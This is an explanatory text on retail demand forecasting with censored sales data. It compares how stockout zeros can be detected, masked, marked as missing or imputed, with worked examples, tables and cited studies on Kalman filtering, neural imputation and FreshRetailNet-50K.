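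Suppose the product that sells on 80% of days has a 1% chance each night of running out and, once out, a 25% chance of being back the next day. A sale shows that the shelf was not empty that day. One day without a sale then raises the probability of an empty shelf only to 5%, because true zeros are much more common than new stockouts. Further zeros raise it to 19%, 47%, 74% and, on the fifth day, 86%. The next sale returns it to zero. With the same chances of running out and restocking, five zeros in a row raise the probability only to 5% for the product that sells on 20% of days.

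The forecaster does not know these probabilities and estimates them from the sales record together with the demand pattern. *A Hidden-Markov Model of Stockout Detection* (2025), a worked example with code, does this for 90 simulated days with an average demand of three units and two stockouts, of seven and ten days. It then finds the most likely sequence of states, using the sales before and after each day. This is an easy case, since seven days in a row without buyers would have a probability below one in a billion. The example also leaves out seasonal and weekday patterns and the higher chance of a stockout after a spike in demand.

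Montoya and Gonzalez (2019), in *A Hidden Markov Model to Detect On-Shelf Out-of-Stocks*, fitted a model to 15 months of daily sales of 14 products at ten stores of a Latin American supermarket chain. The model had an out-of-stock state and two states for low and high demand. It used the share of the store's receipts that included the product, so that a quiet day for the whole store would not look like an empty shelf. The researchers then tested the model against two weeks of daily shelf inspections.

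| Rule for raising an alarm | Empty shelves found | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Any day without a sale | 55% | 37% |
| Two days without a sale, with a joint probability below 5% | 42% | 8% |
| The retailer's own control limits | 57% | 29% |
| Hidden Markov model | 63% | 15% |

The simplest rule flagged every day without a sale as a stockout. It caught only 55% of the days when the shelf was empty, because the store had sold at least one unit on the other 45%. Even a perfect method for sorting zeros would miss those days. On 37% of the days without a sale, the product was on the shelf.

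The hidden Markov model did better partly because it could raise an alarm without a zero. It also relied on the researchers fixing one state at almost no sales. When they let the data determine all three states, 88% of the alarms were false. The model found 77% of empty shelves for products with medium sales and 56% for the slowest-selling group. The test did not cover products that sell once a week, since even the slowest seller was on about 1.5 of every 1,000 receipts, which is several sales a day in a large supermarket.

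An outage probability for each day is useful even when it is far from both 0 and 1. *Estimating Lost Sales for Substitutable Products with Uncertain On-Shelf Availability* uses a related model to estimate which products customers could choose from, and illustrates the harm of relying on inaccurate stock records instead.

### The cost of each mistake

Suppose a product sells four units every second day, so demand averages two a day. A 100-day record has ten outage days, 45 days with a sale and 45 true zeros. Total sales are 180 units. Keeping all the zeros gives an average of 1.8, which is 10% too low. Deleting only the ten outage zeros gives 2.0. Deleting ten true zeros as well gives 180/80, or 2.25, which is 12.5% too high. Deleting every zero gives 4.0.

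Mistakes in opposite directions can cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to. If the forecaster misses all ten artificial zeros and deletes ten true ones, the average is 2.0 again, though the dates are wrong and any weekday pattern is distorted. With a strict cut-off, missed outages will usually be the more common mistake for slow sellers, because their outages must be very long to stand out. *Approximate Bayesian Inference in Linear State Space Models for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2017) shows one product's forecast dropping to zero when its stockout zeros were left in.

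Deleting true zeros is riskier when demand has collapsed. A detection rule removes improbable zeros whatever their cause, so if customers stop buying a sunscreen in September or switch to a new competitor, the rule may delete the days that show the drop and leave the forecast at its summer level. Only outside evidence, such as a stock count or a shelf check, can distinguish such a drop from a stockout.

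Chuang's policy for shelf checks compares the cost of a check with the expected margin lost by leaving a possibly empty shelf alone. Old records can no longer be checked, but the forecaster can weight each zero by the probability that it is real instead of keeping or dropping it entirely. A zero with a 74% chance of being artificial would then count as about a quarter of a day.

### Public data without stockout flags

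Researchers who test forecasting methods on M5 and Favorita face the same problem on a larger scale, since stockout flags are missing for about 30,000 series in M5 and 174,000 in Favorita. Svetunkov and Sroginis illustrate their method with an M5 product, in which it flags several long gaps between 2013 and 2016. The gaps look like stockouts, but M5 has no field that could confirm this. Two teams that clean M5 with different cut-offs will therefore train their models on different histories of the same product, and neither can show that its version is closer to demand. FreshRetailNet-50K is an exception because it has hourly stockout labels.

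## What changes if the gap is marked as missing?

Once the forecaster knows which zeros are artificial, the simplest correction is to treat them as unknown. They then have no effect on the forecast, but the days still count as time passed. How to do this depends on the forecasting method, and some common ways remove only part of the error the zeros cause.

### Deleted rows and empty values

In the running example, customers want 100 units a day, the smoothing weight is 0.3, and a power failure stops sales from Monday to Friday. The quickest way to remove the five resulting zeros is to delete their rows. Simple exponential smoothing ignores dates, so it then goes straight from Sunday's reading to Saturday's. The level stays at 100, which is the correct forecast for Saturday.

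Many methods that allow for the day of the week identify it by counting rows, so deleting a gap misaligns the days after it unless the gap lasts a whole number of weeks. Suppose a bakery sells 80 rolls on each day from Monday to Friday and 150 on each day of the weekend. If five rows are deleted, the next Saturday takes a Monday's position. A method that treats every seventh row as the same day of the week then forecasts 80 rolls for Saturday and Sunday, when customers want 150, and 150 for the following Thursday and Friday, when they want 80. These errors recur every week until the method adjusts to the new positions. Deleting a single Monday makes the Saturday forecast too low and the next Monday's too high.

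Deletion also hides how long the gap was. If demand grows by two units a day and was 100 on the Sunday before the outage, it reaches 112 by Saturday, the next remaining row. A method that treats Saturday as the day after Sunday forecasts 102 and adds part of the ten-unit error to its trend estimate.

It is safer to keep every date and leave the value empty where data is missing. Most software writes an empty value as NaN, short for "not a number". A Google Cloud notebook that prepares data for the forecasting model TimesFM goes through the expected times and enters NaN wherever no record arrived.

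Croston's method forecasts sporadic demand from the size of purchases and the interval between them. Marking the gap as missing leaves its days out of that interval. The interval ending with Saturday's sale is then one available day instead of six calendar days, and the forecast for Sunday stays at 100 instead of dropping to 40.

### The Kalman filter in a gap

The *local level model*, the statistical model behind simple exponential smoothing, shows how a forecaster should treat a missing day. In this model, each day's demand is a level plus random noise, and the level changes by a small random amount from one day to the next. The *Kalman filter* tracks the level by keeping an estimate of it and the variance of the error in that estimate.

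Suppose the forecast error on an ordinary day has a standard deviation of 10 units, and so a variance of 100. With a smoothing weight of 0.3, the variances must then be 70 for the daily noise and 9 for the nightly step. An ordinary day runs as follows:

1. Before the shop opens, the estimate of the level has a variance of 30.
2. The day's forecast error has a variance of 30 + 70 = 100.
3. The reading arrives, and its weight is the level's share of that variance, 30/100 = 0.3.
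4. The reading makes the level more certain, and its variance falls to 30 × 0.7 = 21.
5. The nightly step adds 9, which brings the variance back to 30.

A missing day has no reading, so the third and fourth steps are skipped. The estimate and its variance are then the same after the missing day as before it, as *Missing observations in ARIMA models* (Gómez, Maravall and Peña, 1999) sets out. Only the nightly step remains, and it adds 9 to the variance each night. The estimate stays at 100 through the outage while its variance grows from 30 on Monday morning to 39, 48, 57, 66 and, on Saturday morning, 75.

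Saturday's reading therefore gets a weight of 75/(75 + 70), or 0.52. The standard deviation of the forecast error is the square root of 145, or 12.0 units, which is 20% more than usual. The 95% prediction interval for Saturday runs from 76 to 124, compared with 80 to 120 on an ordinary day. Leaving the zeros in gave an interval of about −17 to 51. Once readings return, the weight comes back down to 0.39 on Sunday, 0.34 on Monday and 0.32 on Tuesday.

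Cipra and Hanzák (2008), in *Exponential Smoothing for Irregular Time Series*, derive the general rule. For a gap of k days after a long unbroken record, with smoothing weight α,

weight of the first reading = (α + kα²) / (1 + kα²),

and the standard deviation of the forecast error is larger than usual by a factor of √(1 + kα²). Putting in 0.3 and five days gives 0.75/1.45 and √1.45, the same figures as above.

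Marking the gap as missing can also affect the smoothing weight that software chooses. With the five zeros left in 100 days of noisy but steady demand, the best-fitting weight was about 0.7. A filter that skips the missing days leaves their errors out of the fit, so the zeros no longer raise the weight. Cipra and Hanzák also divide each squared error by its expected variance. Saturday's squared error then counts only 0.69 times as much as an ordinary day's, because a forecast made across a gap is expected to be less accurate.

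### Two simpler rules

Many forecasters freeze the level during the gap and keep the old smoothing weight of 0.3 when sales resume. For simple exponential smoothing, this is the same as deleting the rows for the gap.

Wright (1986), in *Forecasting Data Published at Irregular Time Intervals Using an Extension of Holt's Method*, proposed a different rule, in which old readings keep losing weight through the gap. In ordinary smoothing, a reading's weight shrinks by 30% each day. By Saturday, the readings from before the outage have aged six days and together carry 0.39 times the weight of the new reading. The new reading's share of the total weight is therefore 1/1.39, or 0.72.

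| Missing days | Weight with a frozen level | Weight from the Kalman filter | Weight from Wright's rule | Standard deviation of the forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 13.8 |
| 28 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 18.8 |

After four weeks, Wright's rule forgets the old record almost entirely, while the filter still gives it a fifth of the weight.

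If Saturday's sales are 100, all three methods give the same forecast. Suppose instead that a fifth of the customers switched to another shop during the outage, and Saturday's sales are 80. The forecast for Sunday is then 94 with the frozen level, 90 with the filter and 86 with Wright's rule, so Wright's rule is closest to the new level of demand. If sales were 80 only because Saturday was a quiet day, the frozen level gives the best forecast and Wright's rule the worst.

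When the local level model holds, the filter is slightly more accurate on average. The standard deviation of Sunday's forecast error is 10.7 units with the filter and 11.0 with either of the other two rules. All three are far better than a Saturday forecast that is 83 units too low.

Cipra and Hanzák compared their version of the filter's rule with Wright's on 12 simulated series, each with 3,000 readings at random intervals. When they fitted the smoothing weight separately for each method, the typical errors were almost identical, with the largest difference being 1.402 against 1.396. In series built with a weight of 0.4, the fitted weight for Wright's method was 0.34 when the intervals were at most two periods and 0.19 when they were up to ten, while the weight for the filter's rule was about 0.4 every time. A shop that uses Wright's method may therefore find that the best weight changes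 when its outages become more frequent, even if demand behaves as before.

A larger weight on the first reading after an outage is risky if that reading includes purchases that customers postponed. If Saturday's sales are 300, including a backlog of 200, the forecast for Sunday is 160 with a frozen level, 203 with the filter and 244 with Wright's rule. Over the following days, the filter's forecasts are too high by a total of about 300 units, compared with 200 for the frozen level. The model treats a high reading after a long gap as a change in the level, so the forecaster has to remove the backlog first.

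For series with a trend, the level should move forward by the trend on each missing day. Wright's paper adapts Holt's method to cover that case, and *Holt-Winters Method with Missing Observations* (1995) extends the approach to seasonal series. In a seasonal method, a missing Monday should leave Monday's factor unchanged.

### One indicator variable for each day

Forecasters who use regression can give each outage day its own *indicator variable*, a flag that is 1 on that day and 0 on all others. The result is the same as if the day were missing.

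Each indicator's coefficient affects only one day, so least squares, which minimises the squared errors, can bring that day's error to exactly zero whatever the other coefficients are. That day's reading therefore has no effect on the other coefficients. For example, if a regression estimates only an average from 23 readings of 100 and five zeros, with an indicator for each zero, the average is 100 and each indicator's coefficient is −100. If the zeros were 999s instead, the average would still be 100 and the coefficients would be 899.

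A single indicator shared by the whole outage does not work the same way. Suppose a shop sells 80 units on Fridays and 160 on Saturdays, and over four weeks it loses one Friday and the Saturday after it. With an indicator for each lost day, the regression estimates 80 and 160. With one shared indicator it estimates 90 and 150, because both lost days are recorded as zero and a single coefficient has to fit them both, which pulls the two weekday estimates together.

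In ARIMA models, each day's reading depends on earlier ones, and the equivalence needs a correction. Gómez and colleagues compare two procedures. One skips the missing days in the Kalman filter. The other fills the gaps with arbitrary numbers, adds one indicator per missing day and fits the model to the completed series. If the model's coefficients are already known, the two agree exactly. The arbitrary number minus its indicator's coefficient equals the filter's expected value for that day, given all the other readings.

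The difference arises when the model's coefficients must also be estimated from the data. The likelihood has one part that depends on the size of the errors and another that depends on how widely the model expects the readings to vary. The indicators remove the effect of the arbitrary numbers from the first part, but the second still counts the missing days as real readings. Gómez and colleagues derive a term that corrects this and prove that the corrected likelihood matches the filter's. They also show that the correction becomes negligible as the record grows, provided the number of missing days stays fixed.

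They then simulated 5,000 series of 100 readings for each combination of model, gap pattern and procedure, and measured how well each procedure recovered the missing values. For a series in which each reading depends on the previous day's random shock, the typical error for one missing reading was 0.741 with skipping and 0.744 with uncorrected indicators. With five missing in a row, the procedures' errors differed by no more than 0.002. Indicators did worse with 20 missing readings, where their errors for isolated missing days were 3–10% larger, with or without the likelihood correction. The corrected version is equivalent to skipping in theory, so the larger errors probably come from the difficulty of estimating 20 more coefficients from 100 readings.

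For one outage week in a few months of data, indicator variables are good enough, and they work in any program that accepts extra inputs. Gómez and colleagues note that the seasonal adjustment program X-12-ARIMA uses the uncorrected version of this method. For a record with many gaps, skipping the missing observations is better.

### Masking in neural networks

A neural network learns by adjusting its internal weights to reduce its total error over many past days. Masking multiplies each day's error by m, which is 0 on outage days and 1 on all others:

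total error = sum of (m × error) / sum of m.

How much masking matters depends on which error the model is trained to reduce. For example, suppose a model must forecast the same distribution for every day, using 28 days of readings that include five outage zeros. Demand on the other days averages 100, with a standard deviation of 10. Without masking, a model that reduces squared errors forecasts the average of all the readings, 82, and one that reduces absolute errors forecasts the median, about 97. Many models forecast *quantiles*, the values that demand should stay below with a given probability. Leaving the zeros in lowers the 10% quantile from 87 to 0, because 18% of the readings are zeros, but lowers the 95% quantile only from 116.4 to 115.5. A shop that stocks up to a high quantile may therefore not notice the problem, but a planner who uses the average or the low end of the range will.

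Vermorel (2022), the founder of the supply-chain software company Lokad, called masking the company's most common technique for this problem. Vermorel objected to the older practice of filling the gap with a forecast because it builds one forecast on top of another. If a shop sells a product only in summer, filling the gap would also mean inventing months of demand that nobody could observe, which masking avoids.

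Pretrained forecasting models, which learn from thousands of series and then forecast new ones without further training, also use masks on their inputs. In *FlexCast* (2026), the network receives each stretch of a series with a mask, a row of ones and zeros marking which values were observed. Unobserved values are entered as zeros, and the mask distinguishes them from real readings of zero. Training hides random stretches and counts the error only on those. Such a network handles a gap in the middle of the record and the future at its end as the same kind of problem.

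### Availability as an input

A mask discards the outage days. The forecaster can instead keep them and add an availability input, which is 1 when customers could buy and 0 when they could not. The model learns that sales are zero when availability is zero. To forecast demand, the forecaster sets availability to 1 for every future day, even days when an outage may well happen. To forecast sales, the forecaster should set it to 0 on days with planned closures and 1 on other days.

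The approach suits pretrained models that accept *known-future* inputs, which are values the forecaster can supply in advance. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026), in *t0*, used their model t0-alpha to forecast daily sales at a drugstore chain, with and without planned promotions, holidays and opening days as inputs. These inputs cut the error by 43%. The test doesn't separate the effect of opening days from that of promotions, and part of the gain must come from knowing which future days will have no sales, which doesn't help estimate demand. Extra inputs made the forecasts worse in 11 of the 30 tasks with known-future inputs, by up to 15%.

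The dates marked as missing have to be right. When Meyer and colleagues shifted the inputs of an electricity-price forecast by 16 hours, the error roughly doubled. Electricity prices react to the grid hour by hour, so that figure is a poor guide to the effect in shops, but a maintenance log that dates a fault from the first complaint produces the same kind of misalignment.

A yes-or-no availability input works best for full-day outages. When an item sells out at five in the afternoon, sales that day were probably high. If the forecaster marks such days as unavailable, the model may learn to associate unavailability with high sales, and setting the input to "available" will then lower the forecast.

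### Zeros in the lagged inputs

Masking and availability inputs can both fail when the model's other inputs still contain the outage zeros. The model with lags in the earlier example used yesterday's sales, sales seven days ago and the 28-day average. If the forecaster masks the five outage days in training but computes these inputs from the raw record, the forecasts are the same as without the mask, 55 for Saturday and 65 for each day from Monday to Friday. Setting an availability input to 1 does not help, because the model has learned to combine it with lags from ordinary days.

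The mask removes five days from the training error, but the 28 days after the outage still count toward it, and each has at least one zero in its inputs. On Saturday, the input for yesterday's sales is zero and the target is 100, so the model learns to rely less on yesterday's sales, even on days when they are a good guide.

The remedy is to mark the outage readings as missing before computing the inputs. The 28-day average then covers the 23 recorded days and comes to 100. The input for yesterday's sales is missing on Saturday, and the input for last week's sales is missing for the five days from Monday. Decision-tree programs such as LightGBM accept missing inputs and learn separately how to handle them, but only from the few training days that follow a gap. A forecaster can instead fill in the last recorded value for the same weekday or the Kalman filter's estimate of the level, both of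 which are simple forms of imputation.

Pretrained models usually scale a series by subtracting the average of its history and dividing by the standard deviation, and zeros recorded during a gap distort both figures. The five zeros in the 28 days above change the average from 100 to 82 and the standard deviation from 10 to about 39, so ordinary day-to-day movements shrink to about a quarter of their proper size. The two pretrained models whose reports describe their scaling avoid this by leaving missing values out of the calculation. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) then puts a zero in the gap, with a mask beside it. After scaling, a zero stands for the series' own average rather than for no sales. Meyer and colleagues also exclude missing steps from the training error.

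### Empty values in software

In all the tools below, the user has to mark the artificial zeros first, because a program that skips empty values will still treat a logged zero as a real reading.

frePPLe's algorithm internally estimates the sales for periods that the user marks as having no data, so the forecaster doesn't see a gap in the calculation. The documentation also warns against flagging the ordinary zeros of a slow-moving item.

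The state-space procedure described in SAS's *Missing Values* accepts missing values in the series to be forecast but not in the other inputs. It can also fail if every value for one calendar month is missing, because the model then has no data to start that month's seasonal estimate. Monthly data from a shop that has closed every August would have this problem.

Nixtla's forecasting service TimeGPT requires data without missing dates. Its guide recommends filling or interpolating missing values, and keeping NaN where no fill makes sense. A tutorial for another Nixtla tool suggests that a missing value in daily retail data most likely means no sales and can be filled with zero. That works if the till writes a row only when it sells something, but if the till lost power, it puts the artificial zeros back.

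The way pretrained models handle missing values has changed quickly. According to *TRACE* (2026), the original TimesFM required users to filter them out beforehand, and TEMPO filled them with zeros. Chronos-2, the t0 models and Datadog's *toto-2* accept gaps as they are. *toto-2* takes a mask along with the data and has a separate switch for missing values. The example in its documentation marks every value as observed and turns the switch off, so a user who copies it will feed every outage zero to the model as a reading. *TS-ICL* (2026) points out that Chronos-2 has no built-in way to estimate the missing values.

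Meyer and colleagues measured how much accuracy pretrained models lose when part of the history is missing. In 12 forecasting tasks, they removed between 10% and 75% of the history and marked it as missing. They compared each model's error with its error on the full history, using a score that covers the whole forecast distribution. The table shows the ratio of the two errors when the missing readings came in contiguous blocks, as in an outage.

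| Share of the history missing | Chronos-2 | TiRex | t0-alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| 25% | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.28 |
| 75% | 1.22 | 1.36 | 1.42 |

An outage that removes a tenth of the record reduces these models' accuracy by 2–3%. When the same share was missing at scattered points, the loss was 7–12%, which surprised the researchers. The models read the series in blocks of consecutive values, and scattered gaps damage every block while a long outage leaves most of them whole. Chronos-2 lost least, partly because it forecast related series together and could use one series where another had a gap. In one bad case that the averages obscure, the error rose between 4.4 and 6.5 times when three quarters of a series of covid deaths was missing at scattered points.

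The experiment chose the gaps at random, so it measures how much having less data hurts the forecast. It doesn't test what happens when gaps tend to fall on busy days.

### When skipping is unbiased

All these methods, from the Kalman filter to the mask, assume that demand on the missing days was like demand on the recorded days, after adjusting for the information the model uses. This is true when the cause of the gap has nothing to do with demand. For the cash machine that engineers took offline every second Monday, it is true only if the model accounts for weekdays.

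Sometimes the model needs information from outside the sales record. Suppose a kiosk sells 60 cold drinks on an ordinary day and 140 on a hot one, and one day in ten is hot. The power grid fails on half of the hot days and never on the others. Marking the outages as missing gives an average of about 64 drinks a day, when average demand is actually 68. Adding temperature to the model corrects this, because the model can estimate hot-day demand from the hot days without outages, and the forecaster can count all the hot days from the weather record. If the power failed on every hot day, there would be no hot-day sales to learn from, and adding temperature would not help.

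Stockouts are harder to handle because past sales cause them. In the vending machine, Wednesday's sales emptied the slot for Thursday. That alone would not bias the Kalman filter, which has already used Wednesday's reading to set its estimate for Thursday. When a gap depends only on recorded values, the data are missing at random in Rubin's sense, and likelihood-based methods can skip the gap. Such a gap can still bias a plain average of the remaining days.

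The machine sold out on Wednesday, so demand was at least six, but the filter treats it as exactly six. Its estimated level is therefore too low at the start of the gap and stays too low until new readings correct it. Marking Wednesday as missing too would lower the estimate further, because dropping sold-out days removes the busiest days from the record.

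## What changes if the gap is filled with estimates?

Imputation is useful for programs that reject empty dates and for models that need a number for last week's sales, but the software then treats the estimates as measurements.

In the running example, the forecaster might replace the five outage zeros with 100s, the level before the power failed. Each filled day matches the forecast, so the level stays at 100 and the forecast for Saturday is right. This is the same as freezing the level, so Saturday's reading gets a weight of 0.30 instead of the Kalman filter's 0.52, and the 95% interval for Saturday stays at 80 to 120 instead of widening to 76 to 124. Under the local level model, that interval contains only about 90% of such Saturdays. If the software estimates the typical error from the last 28 days, the interval gets even narrower, because the five filled days have errors of zero. The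 estimate drops from 10 units to 9.1, and the interval contains about 86% of them.

The low weight matters if demand changed while the shop was dark. Here demand moved to 130 during the outage:

| Readings of 130 since the power returned | Level, gap filled with 100 | Level, gap marked as missing | Level, zeros left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 17 |
| 1 | 109 | 115.5 | 51 |
| 2 | 115 | 121 | 75 |
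| 3 | 120 | 124 | 91 |

The fill costs about six units of accuracy after the first reading. Leaving the zeros in costs more than 60.

### Simple fills

The bakery that sells 80 rolls a day on weekdays and 150 a day on weekends is a harder test. One Saturday a campsite opens nearby and raises demand by a fifth, so the bakery sells 180 rolls. A flood then closes the bakery from Sunday to Wednesday, and on Thursday it sells 96.

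| Day | Demand | Last value | Mean of last 28 days | Straight line | Same-weekday median | Seasonal interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 180 | 180 | 101 | 163 | 150 | 180 |
| Monday | 96 | 180 | 101 | 146 | 80 | 96 |
| Tuesday | 96 | 180 | 101 | 130 | 80 | 96 |
| Wednesday | 96 | 180 | 101 | 113 | 80 | 96 |
| Total | 468 | 720 | 404 | 552 | 390 | 468 |

Copying the *last value* assumes that demand stayed where the last reading left it. Here it gives three weekdays Saturday-level sales, which blurs the weekly pattern. It also repeats any random variation in that reading. If the shop in the running example sold 115 units on the Sunday before the outage, the level would rise to 104.5, and five copies of that Sunday would raise it to 113.

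Filling gaps with the *mean* treats every missing day as an average day. This underestimates weekend demand, overestimates weekday demand, and makes demand look steadier than it is. If five of 28 days are filled with the mean, a true standard deviation of 10 units is estimated as 9.1. A shop that wants a service level of 95% would then stock 115 units instead of 116 and cover demand on 93% of days. That loss is small, but it grows with the share of filled days.

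A *straight line* between the readings on either side of the gap assumes demand moved steadily from one to the other. It ignores differences between days of the week, and the forecaster can't draw it until sales resume. A catch-up spike also distorts it badly. In the running example, when customers postponed 40% of their purchases, Saturday's sales were 300. A line from Sunday's 100 to Saturday's 300 gives a total of 1,000 units for the five lost days, when customers wanted 500.

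The *same-weekday median* fills a missing Monday with the median of, for example, the last four Mondays. It preserves the weekly pattern, and one freak reading barely affects it, so it is a common choice for cash machines. In the bakery example, it misses the extra demand from the campsite, because the earlier weeks came before the campsite opened. Its estimates also vary too little, because the median of four readings has little more than half the standard deviation of a single reading.

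*Seasonal interpolation* removes the weekly pattern first. Saturday's 180 divided by its weekday factor of 1.5 is 120, and Thursday's 96 divided by 0.8 is also 120. The forecaster then interpolates linearly between those two figures and multiplies each missing day's value by that day's factor. The result is exact here only because the example has no noise and the campsite raises demand by the same percentage every day. If Thursday's sales had been ten rolls higher by chance, Wednesday's estimate would be 104 instead of 96.

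Filling an outage with the median can fail completely for slow sellers. If a workshop buys four units of a part every fourth day, the median day has no sales, so the median fill puts the outage zeros back. The mean, one unit a day, preserves the total but makes intermittent demand look steady. After a 12-day outage filled with the mean, Croston's method with a smoothing weight of 0.3 estimates a purchase of about one unit every day. The average is right, but if the shop stocks to that purchase size, it will have only one or two units on the shelf when the workshop next orders four.

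The choice of days to fill can also bias the record. *InvEvolve* (2026), which tests inventory policies on grocery transactions, flags a day as possibly censored if sales are zero or unusually low compared with a local benchmark, then reconstructs demand. Such a rule also flags some days when demand was simply low. If daily demand averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 10, replacing the lowest tenth of ordinary days with the average would raise the average by nearly two units.

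### Kalman smoothing

*Kalman smoothing* estimates demand in the gap from readings on both sides, giving more weight to the side with the more certain estimate, whereas the Kalman filter uses only earlier readings. Smoothing assumes that the model of how demand moves is right. The model can include weekday factors and a trend, so the estimates can follow both.

On Friday night, no sales data has arrived since the outage began, and the smoother fills all five days with 100. On Saturday the shop sells 130, which is 30 more than forecast. The smoother then raises each missing day's fill by a fraction of that 30-unit error. The fraction is the day's level variance (30 on Monday, rising to 66 on Friday) divided by the variance of Saturday's forecast error, 145. Monday's fill becomes 100 + 30 × 30/145, or about 106, and the other days become 108, 110, 112 and 114.

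Ordinary exponential smoothing with a fixed weight of 0.3 gives a level of 115.5 when run over this filled record and Saturday's reading. The filter gives the same level when the gap is marked as missing. The forecaster has to redo the fill after every new reading to keep the two in agreement, which is one reason to mark the gap as missing where the software allows it.

Each smoothed value is still only the middle of a range. Wednesday's fill is 110, but actual demand that day would typically differ from it by about 10 units. A model trained on the fills alone would learn that demand changes more smoothly from day to day than it does.

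### Multiple imputation

Rubin's answer to the missing uncertainty was *multiple imputation*, which fills the gap several times with random draws instead of once with a best guess. It has three steps:

1. Draw plausible values for the missing days, and repeat this m times to make m complete copies of the record.
2. Make the forecast from each copy separately.
3. Average the forecasts, and add the disagreement between the copies to the uncertainty within each one.

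If W is the average variance within a copy and B is the variance between the copies' forecasts, then

total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) × B.

The term 1/m allows for having only a limited number of copies.

In the running example, Monday's value in the first copy might be 112, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. That moves the level to 103.6. Tuesday's value is then drawn from a distribution centered on 103.6, and might be 97. If the next three draws are 118, 109 and 104, the copy's forecast for Saturday is 106. Another copy's forecast might be 95.

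Each copy has a complete record, so its forecast error has the ordinary variance of 100. The forecasts from many copies have a mean of 100 and a variance of 45. The two variances add up to 145, the same as the filter's, and the interval widens to the correct 76 to 124. With only five copies, the formula gives a variance of 100 + 1.2 × 45 = 154 and a slightly wider interval.

The draws have to be correlated from day to day as demand is. If the forecaster draws each of the five days independently around 100, the copies' forecasts have a variance of only about 17, because high and low draws cancel. The total variance is then 117, and more than half of the lost uncertainty is still missing.

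The copies need to be redrawn when a new reading arrives. If Saturday's sales are 130, the copies drawn on Friday night give an average level of 109, the same as the simple fill. Copies redrawn using Saturday's reading give an average level of 115.5.

Multiple imputation corrects the spread of the filled values but not bias in their average. If outages or stockouts tend to fall on busy days for reasons the model leaves out, every imputed dataset will draw from a distribution that understates the missing demand. The forecast interval will then be wide enough but centred too low.

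### Fills that use later data

A *backtest* tests a forecasting method by cutting the record at a past date, forecasting the following days, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. The test is fair only if the method uses no data that arrived after the cut. A filled value can break this rule unnoticed, because it can be dated before the cut but calculated from a reading that came after it.

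Backtesting on a record that a smoother has already filled can make a forecast look more accurate than it was. In the Monday-to-Friday outage, the smoother fills the gap with values of 106 to 114, which partly reflect Saturday's unexpectedly high 130. The backtest then forecasts 109 for Saturday instead of the 100 that the shop could have known on Friday night, so an error of 30 units appears as 21. Filling the gap with a straight line to Saturday's 130 is worse, because it raises the forecast to 115 and the error appears as 15. Over many outages, the smoothed fills would make the typical error on the first day back look like 8.3 units, when it is actually 12.0 and the typical error on an ordinary day is 10.

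Weekday medians, averages and scaling factors leak in the same way if the forecaster computes them from the whole record before cutting it. So do gap-filling neural networks trained on data that includes the test period. The forecaster can avoid this by repeating the fill at every cut, using only the readings available by then. *Accuracy-Preserving Stability Regularization for Large-Scale Retail Demand Forecasting* (2026), an experiment on M5 sales, ran an automated audit that checked, among other things, that training dates came before validation dates and that preprocessing used training data only. Readings from after a gap are safe to use if they were available when the forecast was made, so a forecaster working in June can use February's readings to fill a gap in January.

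Repeating a fill without using later information requires a record of when each value became available. *SupplyChain-JEPA* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) stores every value with the time of the event, the time the information became available, and a status such as observed, censored or missing. In one of its examples, a shipment arrives at hour 28, but the carrier reports it at hour 33. A planner deciding at hour 31 cannot know about the arrival, so a backtest of that decision should not use it. The pharmaceutical design *Phorecaster365* also requires each filled value to keep its original status and a record of the method that produced it. With those labels, a later user can remove the fill, replace it, or exclude it from the training error while still using it as a lagged input.

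### Neural imputation and FreshRetailNet-50K

A neural network learns to fill gaps by predicting recorded values that are hidden from it during training. This assumes that demand in the real gaps relates to the surrounding data in the same way as the hidden values do. If training minimizes average error, the estimates fall near the middle of the likely values and vary too little, as with simpler methods. Generative networks instead produce random draws, which a forecaster can use for multiple imputation.

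The most detailed public test of this approach on stockouts uses FreshRetailNet-50K, which Wang and colleagues built from the records of Dingdong, a Chinese online grocer that delivers from small local warehouses. The dataset has 50,000 series, each for one product at one store, covering 863 perishable products and 898 stores from March to June 2024. Each series records hourly sales and stock status for 90 days, plus seven days for evaluation, along with discounts, holidays and weather. About 20% of the data is out of stock, according to the dataset card. Dingdong multiplied all sales by an undisclosed coefficient, so the figures can be compared with each other but don't show how many units a store sold.

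Simple fills would do poorly on such data. Weekday sales peak at 9 am and 4 pm, while weekends have a single, higher peak at 9 am. Promotions raise sales by a median of 43%, so a median of past Mondays would miss that increase on a discounted Monday.

The recovery keeps recorded sales for hours with stock and uses the network's estimates for hours without. In the strawberry example, it keeps the 100 boxes sold before 11 am and estimates only the rest of the day. Alibaba uses a simpler method of the same kind. *DeepStock* (2026), which trains an ordering policy on Alibaba's data, infers demand on a stockout day by extrapolating from the time when stock ran out. The paper treats the policy's success in use as evidence that the extrapolation was appropriate. This evidence is indirect, because a policy can perform well despite some error in its demand figures.

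Nobody knows the demand during a real stockout, so Wang and colleagues hid sales from hours with stock, in patterns that matched real stockouts, and tested how well seven models could restore them. In the table, the error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by total hidden sales. The bias is total estimated sales minus total hidden sales, divided by total hidden sales.

| Model | How it estimates the gap | Error | Bias | Correlation with stockouts |
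|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | Daily and longer cycles | 27.62% | +1.43% | 0.07 |
| DLinear | Linear trend and seasonal parts | 29.99% | −1.28% | −0.16 |
| iTransformer | Attention across sales, discounts and weather | 33.30% | −2.09% | −0.22 |
| ImputeFormer | Attention across time | 35.65% | −2.62% | −0.26 |
| CSDI | Random draws from a diffusion model | 44.26% | −3.21% | −0.27 |
| GPVAE | Random draws that change smoothly over time | 55.36% | +1.06% | −0.15 |
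| SAITS | Attention across time | 61.54% | −5.97% | −0.50 |

DLinear, by far the simplest of the seven models, came second. Complexity alone evidently didn't help, but using a model suited to the regular peaks in grocery sales did. Even TimesNet's estimates were off by more than a quarter of the hidden sales, though its overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out.

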